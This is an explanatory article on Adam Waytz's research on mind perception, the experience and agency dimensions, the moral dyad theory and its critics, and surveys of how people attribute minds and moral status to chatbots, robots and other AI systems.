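# Adam Waytz on Mind Perception and the Moral Status and Responsibility of Nonhuman Agents

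## When people see minds in other things

Mind perception is the judgment of whether something has a mind and what kind of mind it has. People often make this judgment about one another, mostly without noticing, and they also make it about dogs, gods, companies, cars and computers. They can attribute too much to a mind, as when an owner thinks a dog feels guilty when it doesn't, or overlook a mind, as a surgeon may when they forget that the patient is a person.

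Adam Waytz is a social psychologist who holds a chair in ethics and decision-making at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management. He studies when people judge that something has a mind and how they act on that judgment. The research listed on Kellogg Insight's *Adam Waytz* page ranges from doctors who dehumanize their patients to unease about giving jobs to robots. He did most of his work on mind perception with Kurt Gray, Nicholas Epley, Daniel Wegner, Liane Young and others.

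Whether others see a mind in someone or something can have serious consequences. Waytz, Gray and colleagues (2010), in *Causes and consequences of mind perception*, describe the case of Standing Bear, a Native American who sued the US government in 1879 for recognition as a person. He told the court that his hand was a different color from theirs, but that if he pierced it he would feel pain. They interpret the Supreme Court's 2010 ruling on corporate political speech as a similar dispute, in which five justices in effect treated corporations as having minds to express, while four objected that corporations have no beliefs, feelings or desires.

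Most psychological research on minds concerns theory of mind, the skill of working out what a given mind contains. Someone who wonders whether a dog is jealous or only hungry is using this skill, and has already granted that the dog has a mind. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, regard mind perception as more fundamental than theory of mind, since one has to see some kind of mind before one can ask what is in it. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) reports that, in three small language models, attributions of mind to themselves and to other technology were separable from performance on theory-of-mind tasks. That result does not affect the claim about how people read other people.

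People appear to sort minds along two dimensions, experience and agency. Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007) described how Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Wegner drew these dimensions from a survey about 13 characters, including a frog, a fetus, a robot and God. Experience is the perceived capacity to sense and feel, as in hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. Agency is the perceived capacity to plan, intend, control oneself and act. Gray and colleagues distinguish four profiles: adult humans rate high on both dimensions, God and Google rate high on agency and low on experience, children and animals rate low on agency and high on experience, and the dead and inanimate objects rate low on both.

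Each dimension goes with a moral role. People treat whatever they think can feel as a moral patient, a being that can be wronged or benefited. They treat whatever they think can plan and act as a moral agent, which can do right or wrong and can deserve blame or praise. (An "AI agent", meaning software that carries out tasks, need not be a moral agent in this sense.) A puppy is only a patient, so people protect it from harm but do not accuse it of injustice. A corporation has nearly the opposite status, with plenty of responsibility and few rights.

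The examples in 2012 did not include chatbots, but Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, surveyed 529 people about ChatGPT. They rated it below adults but above infants, animals and robots on thinking. On experience, they rated it below everything except robots. These ratings put ChatGPT close to where Gray and colleagues had placed Google. *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception* disputes the two dimensions found in the 2007 survey and argues for a single one.

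### Causes and consequences

Judging another person involves two minds, the perceiver's and the perceived person's. Waytz and colleagues use this distinction to sort research on mind perception into four categories: its causes in the perceiver, its causes in the thing perceived, its consequences for the perceiver, and its consequences for the thing perceived.

On the perceiver's side, people think about minds when doing so helps them predict and control what happens or gives them company. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me?*, Epley gives the everyday example of a driver who draws no inferences about a car that starts but attributes a mind to one that won't, and gets angry at it. In a laboratory study with marbles that seemed to move by themselves, Waytz and colleagues report, people who had no control over the marbles attributed more intention to them. They also write that lonely people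 see more mind in pets and machines and believe more readily in God, but this finding has since come into doubt.

People also see minds in some things more readily than in others. In *Making sense by making sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) compared people's inferences about predictable and unpredictable products. They found that unpredictability increased anthropomorphism, the attribution of humanlike traits, and above all a humanlike mind, to something that is not human. An erratic machine makes people want control, and that wish leads them to attribute a mind to it, so the cells of the grid are not fully separate. People also see more intention behind harm than behind benefit, probably because a bad event makes them look for a cause. Things that resemble humans seem to have more of a mind too, such as a machine with a humanlike face or body, or an animal or object that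 moves at roughly human speed.

People experience an event differently when they see a mind behind it. An electric shock hurts more when the person receiving it believes that someone gave it on purpose. Waytz and colleagues argue that intended acts matter more because they are likely to happen again and call for a response. People also behave differently when they think another mind is watching them. In experiments that Waytz and colleagues cite, reminders of God made people cheat less and give more money away in an economic game, and even a picture of eyes reduced cheating. They add that the sense of being watched can become excessive, as in paranoid schizophrenia. People who see a wrongdoer also tend to look for a victim, and vice versa, a tendency on which Gray, Young and Waytz later built a larger theory.

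The last cell covers the consequences for whatever is being judged, where the moral stakes are highest. People grant rights to things they think can feel (experience) and assign responsibility to things they think can plan and act (agency). *Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind* applied the 2010 framework to people who stand to gain from hurting animals, and found that seeing animals as more able to feel reduced violence against them.

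How people treat an animal may also affect how much mind they see in it. Waytz and colleagues listed as an open question whether people eat cows because they see little mind in them or see little mind in cows because they eat them. An experiment that Gray and colleagues describe partly supports the second explanation. Participants told to eat beef jerky later ascribed less mind to cows than participants who had eaten cashews. If people can lower their estimate of a mind to suit what they have already done to it, perceived experience is partly an effect of moral treatment as well as a cause of it.

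In their 2010 paper, Waytz and colleagues think that seeing too little mind in other people is likely to be a more serious ethical problem in everyday life than seeing too much. People who deny that others have warmth and feeling come to see them as cold and robotic, which encourages active harm. Denying others' competence and self-control leads people to see them as animal-like or servile, which seems to license confining them and taking away their rights. Seeing too much mind can also do harm, as when some parents ascribe intent to an infant's misbehavior and abuse the child in retribution. History offers plenty of support for the ranking, but it is still a judgment, because no one has compared the two errors on a common scale. The judgment is also about how people see other people, and it was made more than a decade before machines could hold a fluent conversation with hundreds of millions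 of users.

### Two causes tested on chatbots

Gray, Yam, Waytz and two co-authors later applied the scheme to machines in *The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*. They group the conditions under which people see humanlike minds in machines under human likeness, the motive to predict and control, and the motive for social connection. Recent experiments with chatbots are relevant to the first and third.

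In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) asked what makes a chatbot seem human when it has no face or body. Their 115 participants, whose average age was about 21, each had 18 interactions with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 participants, the researchers instructed the chatbot to vary its warmth and competence independently, with each set to minimal, medium or maximal, so that everyone encountered all nine combinations twice. For the other 57, they used the same design but varied two kinds of empathy instead, understanding what the user thinks and feels and seeming to share the user's feelings. The conversations were about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships, and participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every two interactions.

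Raising the chatbot's warmth from minimal to maximal increased ratings of its human-likeness by 1.3 points, with 1.0 of that gain coming between minimal and medium warmth. Competence had no significant effect on human-likeness, but it raised trust by 2.3 points, compared with 0.6 for warmth. Both kinds of empathy also raised human-likeness, by half a point or less. In the warmth and competence group, people who talked about relationships or healthy living rated the chatbot's human-likeness at 4.1 on average, compared with 3.3 for those who talked about biology or history.

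This fits the older theory rather well. Waytz and colleagues had matched warmth with experience and competence with agency, and observed that people seem robotic to those who see them as lacking warmth. A chatbot that shows warmth loses the coldness that marks it as a machine. Competence may have less effect because people already expect it of a computer, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

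The fit is imperfect because ratings of human-likeness don't measure perceived experience or agency. Someone can find a chatbot humanlike in manner without believing that it feels anything. All the participants knew they were talking to an AI system, which may have weakened the effect. Kadambi and colleagues conclude that chatbots were most humanlike when they seemed both capable and kind, but their own tests give this little support, since neither competence nor its interaction with warmth significantly changed human-likeness. A Google award supported the study, and three of its authors work at Google or Google DeepMind.

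Research on the desire for company as a motive goes back further, and its results are more mixed. In *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (2008), Epley, Waytz and two colleagues reported that people anthropomorphized more if they were chronically lonely or if the experimenters had made them feel lonely. One method was to tell participants that psychological testing had shown their social outlook to be bleak, according to Live Science's *The Real Reason We Dress Pets Like People*. A later, much larger study also found that lonely people ascribed more human traits to gadgets, but anxiety about close relationships predicted this tendency better than loneliness did, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to “Reconnect” Through Anthropomorphism*.

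In *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) reported a later preregistered replication with 885 participants. They found weak or no support for the link with chronic loneliness. Chambers (2024), in *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, the editorial assessment of that study, calls it broadly a non-replication. The replication tested only the correlation and did not repeat the experiments that induced loneliness. It found better support for the role of the wish for control, as people anthropomorphized gadgets more when they thought the gadgets were less controllable.

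A randomized trial of a companion chatbot suggests what may have gone wrong in research on loneliness. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a chatbot that users treat as a friend or partner, or playing word games. 155 people finished, 78 in the chatbot group. On the first day, before anyone knew which task they would get, participants filled in a standard loneliness scale and a short new scale of their desire to connect, with items about wanting company or someone to talk to right now. Later surveys measured how much experience, agency, consciousness and human-likeness they attributed to the chatbot or the games.

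Loneliness on the first day had almost no correlation with later anthropomorphism of the chatbot (0.03). The desire to connect did correlate with it (0.40), and this relation held in each of the three later surveys. Among the people who played word games, the desire to connect had little correlation with seeing minds in the games (0.07). Guingrich and Graziano suggest that people can be lonely without being moved to seek company, and that the urge to seek it is what matters. If so, some earlier loneliness experiments may have unintentionally stirred up a wish for company.

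That would preserve a narrower version of the cause Waytz and his colleagues proposed, but the evidence is weaker than the randomized design suggests. The researchers randomly assigned people to use the chatbot, but they did not assign the desire for company, so its link with anthropomorphism is a correlation among 78 people, and some third trait could explain both. In a further exploratory analysis, general attitudes toward AI predicted anthropomorphism alongside the desire to connect.

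In the trial, people who saw more of a mind in Replika also reported that it had affected their social lives more, mostly for the better. However, a separate questionnaire on their social health showed no such difference, and the chatbot group as a whole ended up about as lonely as the word-game group.

### Perceived minds and actual minds

Some of the people in the control group attributed mental states to a word puzzle. Nobody would take this as evidence about puzzles, and the same caution applies to a chatbot, where the temptation is greater. What people see can shift while the machine stays exactly as it was. In *Portraying large language models as machines, tools, or companions*, people who watched a short video that presented language models as companions went on to attribute more mental capacities to them. (Stone tried something similar with the wording of news stories and found no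 effect, so the shift is not automatic.)

The theory covers only how people perceive minds. Gray and colleagues say that a moral judgment needs no "objective" agent or sufferer, only the perception of them, and that even self-report and brain measurements leave other minds ultimately inaccessible. Popular belief is a poor substitute for such measurements. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, note that users' beliefs about the experiences of these systems often diverge from expert opinion. In 2022 a Google engineer declared that the chatbot he worked with must be sentient, and Google fired him, in part because others were unconvinced. Research on mind perception may help explain why he saw a mind there and they did not, but it cannot settle who was right.

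## The claim that every moral judgment involves an agent and a sufferer

In 2012 Gray and colleagues argued that one pattern underlies moral judgments of seemingly unrelated acts such as murder, incest, treason and flag burning. The pattern is a mind that intends harm paired with a mind that suffers it, which they call the moral dyad. Some psychologists have concluded that people judge such acts by several separate standards.

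Gray and colleagues begin with the link between agency and blame and the link between experience and protection. If both links hold, a wrong should require two minds, one that intends and one that suffers. They compare a wrong that lacks one of these minds to hitting a tennis ball against a wall, which hardly counts as tennis.

People should then condemn an act more when the intention is worse, the suffering is greater, or the agent causes it more directly. Older research fits this prediction well. People blamed a driver who ran a stop sign more if the driver was hurrying home to hide cocaine than to hide an anniversary present. They also judged a drug company more harshly for raising the price of an important drug directly than for raising it through another company.

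Gray and colleagues also make the disputed claim that people see a victim even in acts that seem to have none. The victim doesn't have to be real, and the injury can be emotional or even spiritual. Someone who condemns promiscuity may be thinking of disease or damnation. The activist Anita Bryant, who campaigned against gay rights in the 1970s, wrote that homosexuality tore families apart and harmed children. On this account, the harm she perceived was what made homosexuality seem wrong to her, rather than an addition to a separate objection about purity.

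### What "essence" means

The 2012 article describes mind perception as the "essence" of morality. Gray and colleagues explain what they mean by "essence" with a series of drawings in which Picasso reduced a bull to about a dozen lines. The last drawing matches no particular bull, but anyone can see that it is a bull. They also point out that some Chihuahuas have no hair and basenjis don't bark, yet the word "dog" still brings to mind a furry animal that barks. They intend the moral dyad as a cognitive template of this kind, a picture of the typical wrong that people use to understand other wrongs.

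If an agent and a sufferer are only typical of moral judgments, a wrong with no sufferer doesn't refute the theory. But Gray and colleagues also call perceived suffering "a core feature of all immoral acts", a claim that a single clear exception would refute. Their reply to the commentaries, *The Moral Dyad* (2012), refers to "prototypes or exemplar sets", meaning typical or remembered cases with which people compare a new one. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* objects that this fits poorly with the rest of the theory, whose proponents describe an intentional agent and a suffering patient as though a moral situation had to contain both.

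*Two Minds vs Two Philosophies* offers a reading between the two. It uses a story about a prince who breaks a rule involving an orphan named Viola. The story leaves open the possibility that he is secretly adopting her, but readers still feel that she will suffer. On this reading, people tend to imagine a victim even when an act has none. Researchers can test this claim about what people do.

### The evidence from 2012

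Much of the direct evidence came from a manuscript by Gray and Ward that was still under review when the article appeared. In one study, they asked about 100 people from diverse cultures to name a morally wrong act. Direct harm to another person, such as murder or rape, made up 51% of the answers. Another 19% named stealing, 10% cheating or lying, and 7% adultery. Homosexuality, bribery, gossip and a few other answers together made up less than 10%. This is good evidence that harm is the wrong that typically comes to mind first, but it cannot show whether the people who answered "lying" or "homosexuality" were thinking of a victim.

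In another study, participants rated the wrongness of various acts and reported whether each had harmed someone. Participants, including conservatives, saw victims in disloyal, disobedient and impure acts as well as in cruel and unfair ones. The researchers had told them not to justify their answers, hoping they would feel no need to invent a victim to defend a judgment.

Gray and Ward used the flag-burning study to look for a less deliberate link. All participants read about someone burning a flag. Some then rated how painful it would be to cut a finger or stub a toe, while others rated how gross they found a glass of vinegar or a tin of sardines. The more wrong people thought the flag burning was, the more painful they thought the injuries would be. Ratings of the food showed no such pattern, so a bad mood probably doesn't explain the result. However, the result is a correlation, since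 Gray and Ward did not change how wrong the flag burning seemed, and people who dread pain more may also be stricter judges.

In the priming study, people saw one word and then responded to another. They responded faster to "harmful" after seeing "unfair", "disloyal" or "impure" than to those words after seeing "harmful". Words unrelated to morality did not speed up responses to "harmful". Gray and colleagues take the asymmetry as a sign that harm is the broader concept to which the others belong. The experimenters controlled which words people saw, so the result is more than a correlation between people's attitudes. But it measures how closely people associate words, and a person can associate impurity with harm without condemning impure acts for being harmful.

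Further evidence comes from people who perceive minds differently. In a survey, people who scored higher on a questionnaire about autistic traits attributed less agency to adult humans, but no less experience. People who scored higher on a psychopathy scale attributed less experience to adults, children and animals. If moral judgment depends on perceiving minds, the first group should have trouble judging responsibility, and the second should care less about victims. Other studies fit these predictions. Adults diagnosed with Asperger's syndrome blamed people unusually heavily for accidental harm, and psychopaths have difficulty recognizing and sharing emotions.

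These findings are all correlational and come from different samples. One experiment gives firmer, causal support for part of the theory, the claim that perceived intention matters. When researchers used magnetic stimulation to disrupt activity in the right temporo-parietal junction, a brain region that people use when thinking about minds, participants gave less weight to what a wrongdoer had intended and more to what had happened. The experiment leaves open whether every wrong also needs a sufferer.

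### Dyadic completion and moral typecasting

If people's template for moral judgment has two parts, an agent and a sufferer, they should fill in whichever is missing. Gray and colleagues call this dyadic completion and compare it to an optical illusion in which three notched circles make people see a triangle that nobody has drawn. For example, people see a victim behind a flag burning, and when they see suffering, they look for someone who meant it.

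When people cannot find a person responsible for suffering, they may settle on something else. In medieval France, a court convicted and hanged a pig that had been found beside a dead child. More often people turn to gods, spirits or witches. Gray and Wegner found that US states with poorer health, which they used as a measure of suffering, had a larger share of residents who strongly believed in God. This correlation is rather crude evidence, since states also differ in wealth, history and much else, and it doesn't show that the people who suffered were the ones who believed. An experiment with a money-sharing game is more persuasive. People who received an unfair share were more likely to think an intentional agent was responsible.

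Moral typecasting is the idea that once people have assigned someone the role of agent or patient in a moral act, they come to see that person as generally an agent or generally a patient. Gray and colleagues named it after the typecasting of actors such as Leonard Nimoy, whom audiences took to be as rational as Spock, his character in *Star Trek*. They reason that a wrong requires two different people, since taking money from your own wallet isn't theft, and that people extend this division of roles from acts to persons. The extension isn't logical, because a thief can be robbed the next day, but it is supposed to describe a habit of thought.

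In experiments by Gray and Wegner, people thought that both heroes and villains would feel less pain from an injury than others would. They were also more willing to let heroes be harmed, despite their good deeds. The same habit helped victims, since people who presented themselves as victims escaped blame more easily than those who presented themselves as heroes.

This claim seems to clash with the finding that people rate adults high on both agency and experience. Gray and colleagues answer that the two dimensions are independent in general but inversely related when people make moral judgments. A more serious difficulty is that many studies have found that people blame victims. Gray and colleagues reply that participants in those studies often felt uncomfortable or complicit, and that people with no part in an act of torture blamed its victim less the more he suffered.

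### What the template predicts for machines

The 2012 article reports no experiment on machines, so the predictions that follow are inferences from the template.

Unexplained harm should make a machine look intentional. If a self-driving car swerves for no visible reason and kills a pedestrian, people should see more purpose in the swerve than if the car ends up on the grass. Unpredictability alone leads people to see minds in products, so a fair test would hold it constant and vary only the suffering. The effect should also be stronger when no human is available to blame, as with the pig. But a machine usually has a manufacturer, a programmer and an owner, and any of them would complete the dyad. The template predicts that people will look for an agent, but not which one they will choose.

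Typecasting implies that people should see a machine as less able to suffer once they regard it as a wrongdoer. This may be hard to detect with an ordinary industrial robot, because people already attribute so little experience to it. A companion chatbot whose users think it has feelings would be a better test. If it gave one user cruel advice, the others should doubt that it has feelings, even though the advice isn't evidence for or against them. People should also attribute less experience to a robot that rescued people from a fire, because they would see it as a moral agent too.

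Conversely, the template implies that someone who sees a person deliberately beating a robot should be inclined to think the robot can be hurt. It also implies that people should blame a chatbot less for what it does if they think of it as mistreated.

### Wrongs that seem to harm no one

Several psychologists published commentaries alongside the 2012 article. In *Is Anything Sacred Anymore?*, Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012) agreed that one person intentionally harming another is the archetypal wrong, and that harm probably outweighs every other moral concern. They rejected the stronger claim that nothing can seem wrong unless someone seems to suffer. Their main counterexamples involve things people hold sacred. One of the three had worn a gold necklace from their late mother for 25 years. It might have sold for $200, but its owner was revolted by the thought of selling it for even 20 times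 that. It is hard to say who the sale would have hurt.

A better-known example is a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt about a brother and sister who use contraception, have sex and enjoy it. Many people continue to condemn the pair after running out of reasons. Gray and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They compare such people to a visitor on the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon who knows she is safe but is still terrified. Similarly, people may still feel intuitively that an act is harmful even when they know it is harmless.

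That explanation is possible, but it makes the theory hard to refute. If people can sense harm while denying it, no story can be shown to be harmless in the minds of those who condemn it. The theory's defenders therefore need a measure of sensed harm that doesn't depend on the moral verdict, and the flag-burning and priming studies were early attempts at one. Ditto and colleagues raised a related worry about stretching the word "harm" to cover damage to souls and institutions. Gray and colleagues had treated disgust as a rough warning of possible suffering, and the commentators asked why hunger and thirst would not count as such warnings too.

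Ditto and colleagues also pointed out that people sometimes prefer the more harmful option. For example, many people think it would be wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop a train that is about to kill five workers. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the template describes an agent harming a patient and doesn't compare numbers of deaths. Pushing the man fits that description far better than failing to stop the train. It is harder to explain why all eight Republican presidential candidates on stage at a 2011 debate rejected a hypothetical deal that offered $10 in spending cuts for each $1 in tax increases. Ditto and colleagues think that compromise on taxes had itself become taboo.

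### Which comes first, the harm or the verdict

Even if people see a victim in every wrong, they may see the victim because they have already condemned the act. Ditto and colleagues suggest that people adjust their beliefs to form a consistent story. On their account, someone who feels that an act is wrong will look for a culprit and a victim, and will see more suffering the stronger the feeling is. They call this moral coherence and regard dyadic completion as a good example of it.

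Liu and Ditto tested the idea with essays on the death penalty. Some participants read that executions are inherently wrong because it is always wrong to take a life on purpose. Others read that executions are the only just response to murder. Neither essay mentioned practical consequences. Still, those who read the essay against the death penalty became less convinced that executions deter crime and gave higher estimates of the risk of executing innocent people. In a separate survey of more than 1,500 people, the more firmly respondents thought an act such as harsh interrogation was wrong whatever its benefits, the less they expected it to work.

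The experiment shows that a moral argument can change what people believe about harm, but not that people can begin to condemn an act without perceiving any harm, since an essay about deliberately killing someone already describes an agent and a victim. Ditto and colleagues acknowledge that the findings do not directly address the strongest version of the theory.

Later versions of the claim are more moderate. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2017) describe immoral acts as ones that break a norm, provoke negative feelings and seem harmful, and they accept that perceived harm and condemnation can each influence the other. They still hold that moral judgments rest on perceived harm, and reject the idea that it is only an afterthought. The two camps now disagree about whether condemnation can ever start from something other than perceived harm.

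The answer would affect how to interpret people's sympathy for machines. Someone who sees a person kick a robot dog might object because the dog seems to feel pain. On the coherence account, they might instead find the kick ugly or cruel, and then conclude that the dog felt something. They would report the same belief about the robot in both cases, but that belief would explain their objection only in the first case. No study described here has tested this on a robot.

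### Purity, loyalty and authority

The main rival is moral foundations theory, which Haidt and Jesse Graham developed with others. It divides morality into concerns about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. According to the theory, liberals rely mostly on the first two, while conservatives give weight to all five. Gray and colleagues don't dispute that people disagree about loyalty or purity, but they claim that those who moralize such things do so because they see suffering in them.

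The two sides debated this on the blog of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP). SPSP's *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement* defended dyadic morality, arguing that conservatives see sex and religion as sources of harm and need no separate sense of purity to moralize them. It cited a letter from a Southern Baptist preacher thanking the researchers for recognizing that his congregation opposed gay marriage because they thought it harmful. The letter is only an anecdote, and on the coherence account the congregation could have judged gay marriage wrong first and come to see it as harmful afterward. SPSP's *Volkswagen Moral Psychology* replied by likening the theory to diesel cars that pass emissions tests by behaving differently during them. It granted that reducing morality to harm is parsimonious, but doubted that the theory could also fit the evidence and respect cultural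 differences as well as its proponents claimed. Haidt (2014), in *The Pursuit of Parsimony*, is wary of simplicity more generally, describing parsimony as good to have but bad to pursue too vigorously.

Suicide is a useful test case because the agent and the sufferer are the same person. In 2012 Gray, Young and Waytz, who proposed that harm underlies all moral judgment, argued that people find a victim in the bereaved family, or a culprit in whoever drove the person to suicide. But Young later co-wrote *Purity matters more than harm in moral judgments of suicide* (Rottman, Kelemen and Young, 2014), which defended the conclusion in its title against a critique by Gray.

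Gray and like-minded researchers have responded by questioning whether purity is a distinct concern. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* argues that researchers have greatly overstated the truth and usefulness of moral foundations theory. Its authors describe themselves as advocates of dyadic morality. One suspicion about the evidence for purity is that the impure acts in experiments tend to be bizarre, so people may be reacting to the weirdness.

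In *Disentangling Weirdness from Moral Purity*, Boots (2025) tested whether weirdness explained the special pattern for purity by adding acts that were both weird and harmful. If it did, these acts should have shown the same pattern, but they didn't. People judged harmful acts more severely when the acts were more extreme, whether or not they were weird, but were insensitive to how extreme an impure act was. This supports separate mechanisms for harm and purity. However, the study is a master's project, and a difference in sensitivity doesn't establish that people saw no victim in the impure acts.

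Research on politics gives the dyadic view more support. *Liberals and conservatives see different victims* traces political disagreements to assumptions about who is especially vulnerable to harm. Liberals tend to divide the world into vulnerable groups and their oppressors, while conservatives see vulnerability as more evenly spread. According to PsyPost's *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, conservatives rate the powerful and the divine as easier to harm than liberals do. These assumptions usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgment better than moral foundations did, and changing them experimentally changed people's moral evaluations. This is causal evidence, which the 2012 studies lacked, that perceived vulnerability affects moral judgment, but it does not rule out other influences.

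Some evidence also conflicts with the predictions of moral foundations theory. *Values in Context*, by Teas, Hanson and colleagues, reports five studies with 3,327 participants on four political issues. Liberals and conservatives differed in how the foundations related to their moral convictions, but the differences varied by issue and did not always match the theory. These results do not by themselves show that every moral judgment involves an agent and a sufferer.

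The theory also faces the opposite challenge, from harms that people do not consider wrong. Royzman and Borislow call these "wrongless harms" and argue that most traditional models, including dyadic morality, cannot account for them. They propose that people judge an act by comparing it with remembered examples. Kurthy and Sousa contend that a harmful act seems wrong because it seems unjust. If either account is right, people can clearly see an intentional agent and a suffering patient without judging the act wrong.

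## Surveys of which beings and machines deserve moral concern

A web survey gave rise to the claim that people protect whatever they think can feel and hold responsible whatever they think can plan. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) analyzed 2,399 questionnaires from 2,040 people. Each questionnaire applied a single question, such as which of two characters was more able to feel pain, to all 78 possible pairs of 13 characters. There were 24 questions, 18 about mental capacities and six about the respondents' own attitudes to the characters, with an average of about 100 questionnaires per question.

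Seven of the characters were living humans, ranging from a seven-week-old fetus to the respondent. The others were a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet that reacted to people with its gaze, facial expressions and babbling.

Gray and colleagues averaged the answers for each character and looked for capacities that rose and fell together from one character to the next. Two factors, experience and agency, accounted for 97% of the variation. Eleven capacities, led by hunger, fear and pain, correlated mainly with experience, and seven, led by self-control, morality and memory, correlated mainly with agency.

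Two of the attitude questions produced the moral results. Respondents chose which character would be more painful for them to harm, and their answers correlated 0.85 with experience but only 0.26 with agency. They also chose which character would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death, and those answers correlated 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience.

These correlations are striking, but each rests on only 13 data points, one per character, however many people took part. A different set of characters might have produced different results. The harm question measures respondents' own reluctance to harm a being, which is not quite the same as thinking that it has a right to protection. Respondents also chose which character to save from destruction, which seems just as close to moral concern, and those answers were related to both dimensions.

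### One dimension, two or three

The two factors, experience and agency, overlap more than their names suggest. *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) lists the loadings, which measure how closely each capacity goes with each factor. Hunger has a loading of 0.97 on experience and 0.15 on agency, and self-control is nearly the reverse. But consciousness and thought, two of the capacities people argue about most in debates about machines, load almost equally on both factors (0.71 and 0.69 for consciousness, 0.68 and 0.73 for thought).

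The paper credits experience with 88% of the variation and agency with 8%, but these are the shares before rotation, a standard step that redistributes the variation so that each factor is easier to interpret. The loadings imply that each rotated factor accounts for a little under half. The 88% still indicates that characters with more of one capacity usually had more of the others too, which is why a single dimension remains a real possibility.

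Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) objected that average ratings of 13 very different characters show how the characters differ, but not necessarily how people group capacities when they think about any one being. They had people rate a being, such as a beetle or a robot, on 40 capacities and found three groups, which they called body, heart and mind. Body includes hunger and pain, heart includes embarrassment and pride, and mind includes remembering and seeing. The 2007 survey had put hunger and embarrassment together under experience. If the three-part scheme is right, someone could think that a chatbot feels affection but not pain, and a single score for experience would hide the difference.

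### People who see more minds than others

People also differ in how readily they see minds. Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley (2010), in *Who Sees Human?*, developed a questionnaire to measure a person's general tendency to anthropomorphize. The HRI Scale Database's *Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ)* (2025) lists its 15 questions, five about animals and ten about technology and nature. The questions cover intentions, free will, consciousness, emotions and having a mind of one's own, with three on each. For example, people rate to what extent the average fish has free will, a television set experiences emotions, or the wind has intentions.

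Respondents answer on a scale from 0 to 10, according to *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour*. They also answer 15 control questions about ordinary properties, such as how lethargic the average camera is, which help identify people who give high ratings regardless of the property or the thing being rated.

People with higher scores showed more moral care and concern for nonhuman agents, placed more responsibility and trust in them, and were more open to their social influence. These results fit both halves of the theory but don't test each half separately, because the total score combines questions about feeling with questions about intending. The animal questions have another problem, since a person who says a cheetah has emotions may be right. The questionnaire scored 69% on the database's quality checklist. According to the database,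 the developers tested reliability and validity but did not explain how they chose the number of factors.

This tendency may have little effect on attitudes to particular machines. In *“Cute Companion” or “Awful Thing”* (2026), a study of robot pets, scores explained about 4% of the variation in people's receptivity to robots as companions (a correlation of 0.21) and about 6% of the variation in how alive the robots seemed. The link with moral concern could be stronger or weaker, since someone can want a robot pet without thinking it would be wrong to hurt one.

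### A survey of 14 AI systems

Most early surveys covered one or two robots, or "AI" in general. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 real AI systems with 12 other entities. The 975 participants matched the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each rated a random 13 of the 26 entities after seeing a picture and a two-sentence description of each one. The AI systems included ChatGPT, the companion chatbot Replika, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, a Tesla Full Self-Driving car, a robot puppy called Jennie, and Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. The other entities included a plate, a river, an ant, a corporation and an adult human.

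Participants rated each entity on four qualities, giving two ratings from 0 to 100 for each quality. They rated its experience by its capacity for pain and for pleasure, and its agency by its capacity to plan and to control itself. They rated it as a moral patient by how wrong it would be to harm it and how much moral concern it deserved. They rated it as a moral agent by how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how responsible it would be for a bad outcome. The table shows the average ratings, rounded to whole points.

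| Quality | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Lowest of all 26 | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | Roomba, 5 | Jennie, 17 | Plate, 4 | 97 |
| Agency | Jennie, 22 | Cicero, 39 | Rock, 4 | 94 |
| Moral patient | Roomba, 18 | Jennie, 36 | Rock, 12 | 95 |
| Moral agent | Roomba, 23 | Tesla car, 55 | Plate, 9 | 94 |

People rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. Even Jennie, which has a lifelike body and responds to touch, was rated far below an ant. Eighteen years earlier, respondents had similarly rated the robot Kismet about as capable of experience as the dead woman. In the newer survey, ratings of agency were higher, and Cicero's was statistically indistinguishable from a chicken's.

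The moral ratings were higher than the mental ones. The Tesla car ranked with a chimpanzee as a moral agent, and ChatGPT ranked with a cat. All 14 systems ranked below the ant as moral patients. Ladak and colleagues cite other surveys with similarly low results. People in one survey showed less moral concern for robots and AI than for apple trees and murderers. People in another weakly supported protecting AI systems from cruelty and did not support any of the ten other rights listed.

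Perceived experience still mattered for the AI systems. An extra 10 points of experience went with 4.3 more points as a moral patient, compared with only 2 for an extra 10 points of agency, as the theory predicts. But experience also counted for nearly as much as agency in ratings of the systems as moral agents (2.6 points against 2.8), which the theory does not predict. For the entities that weren't AI, experience had no independent relation to moral agency. Perhaps people doubt that a machine can be responsible, and some sign of feeling eases the doubt, but the survey did not test this.

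Ratings of experience and agency together explained only 18% of the variation in AI systems' ratings as moral patients and 11% in their ratings as moral agents. This may be partly because nearly all the systems were rated very low on experience, so those ratings varied too little to explain much. Other factors clearly mattered too. Cicero had the highest agency rating but the third-lowest rating as a moral agent, probably because a program that plays a board game can't do much harm. The four systems rated highest as moral patients all had physical bodies.

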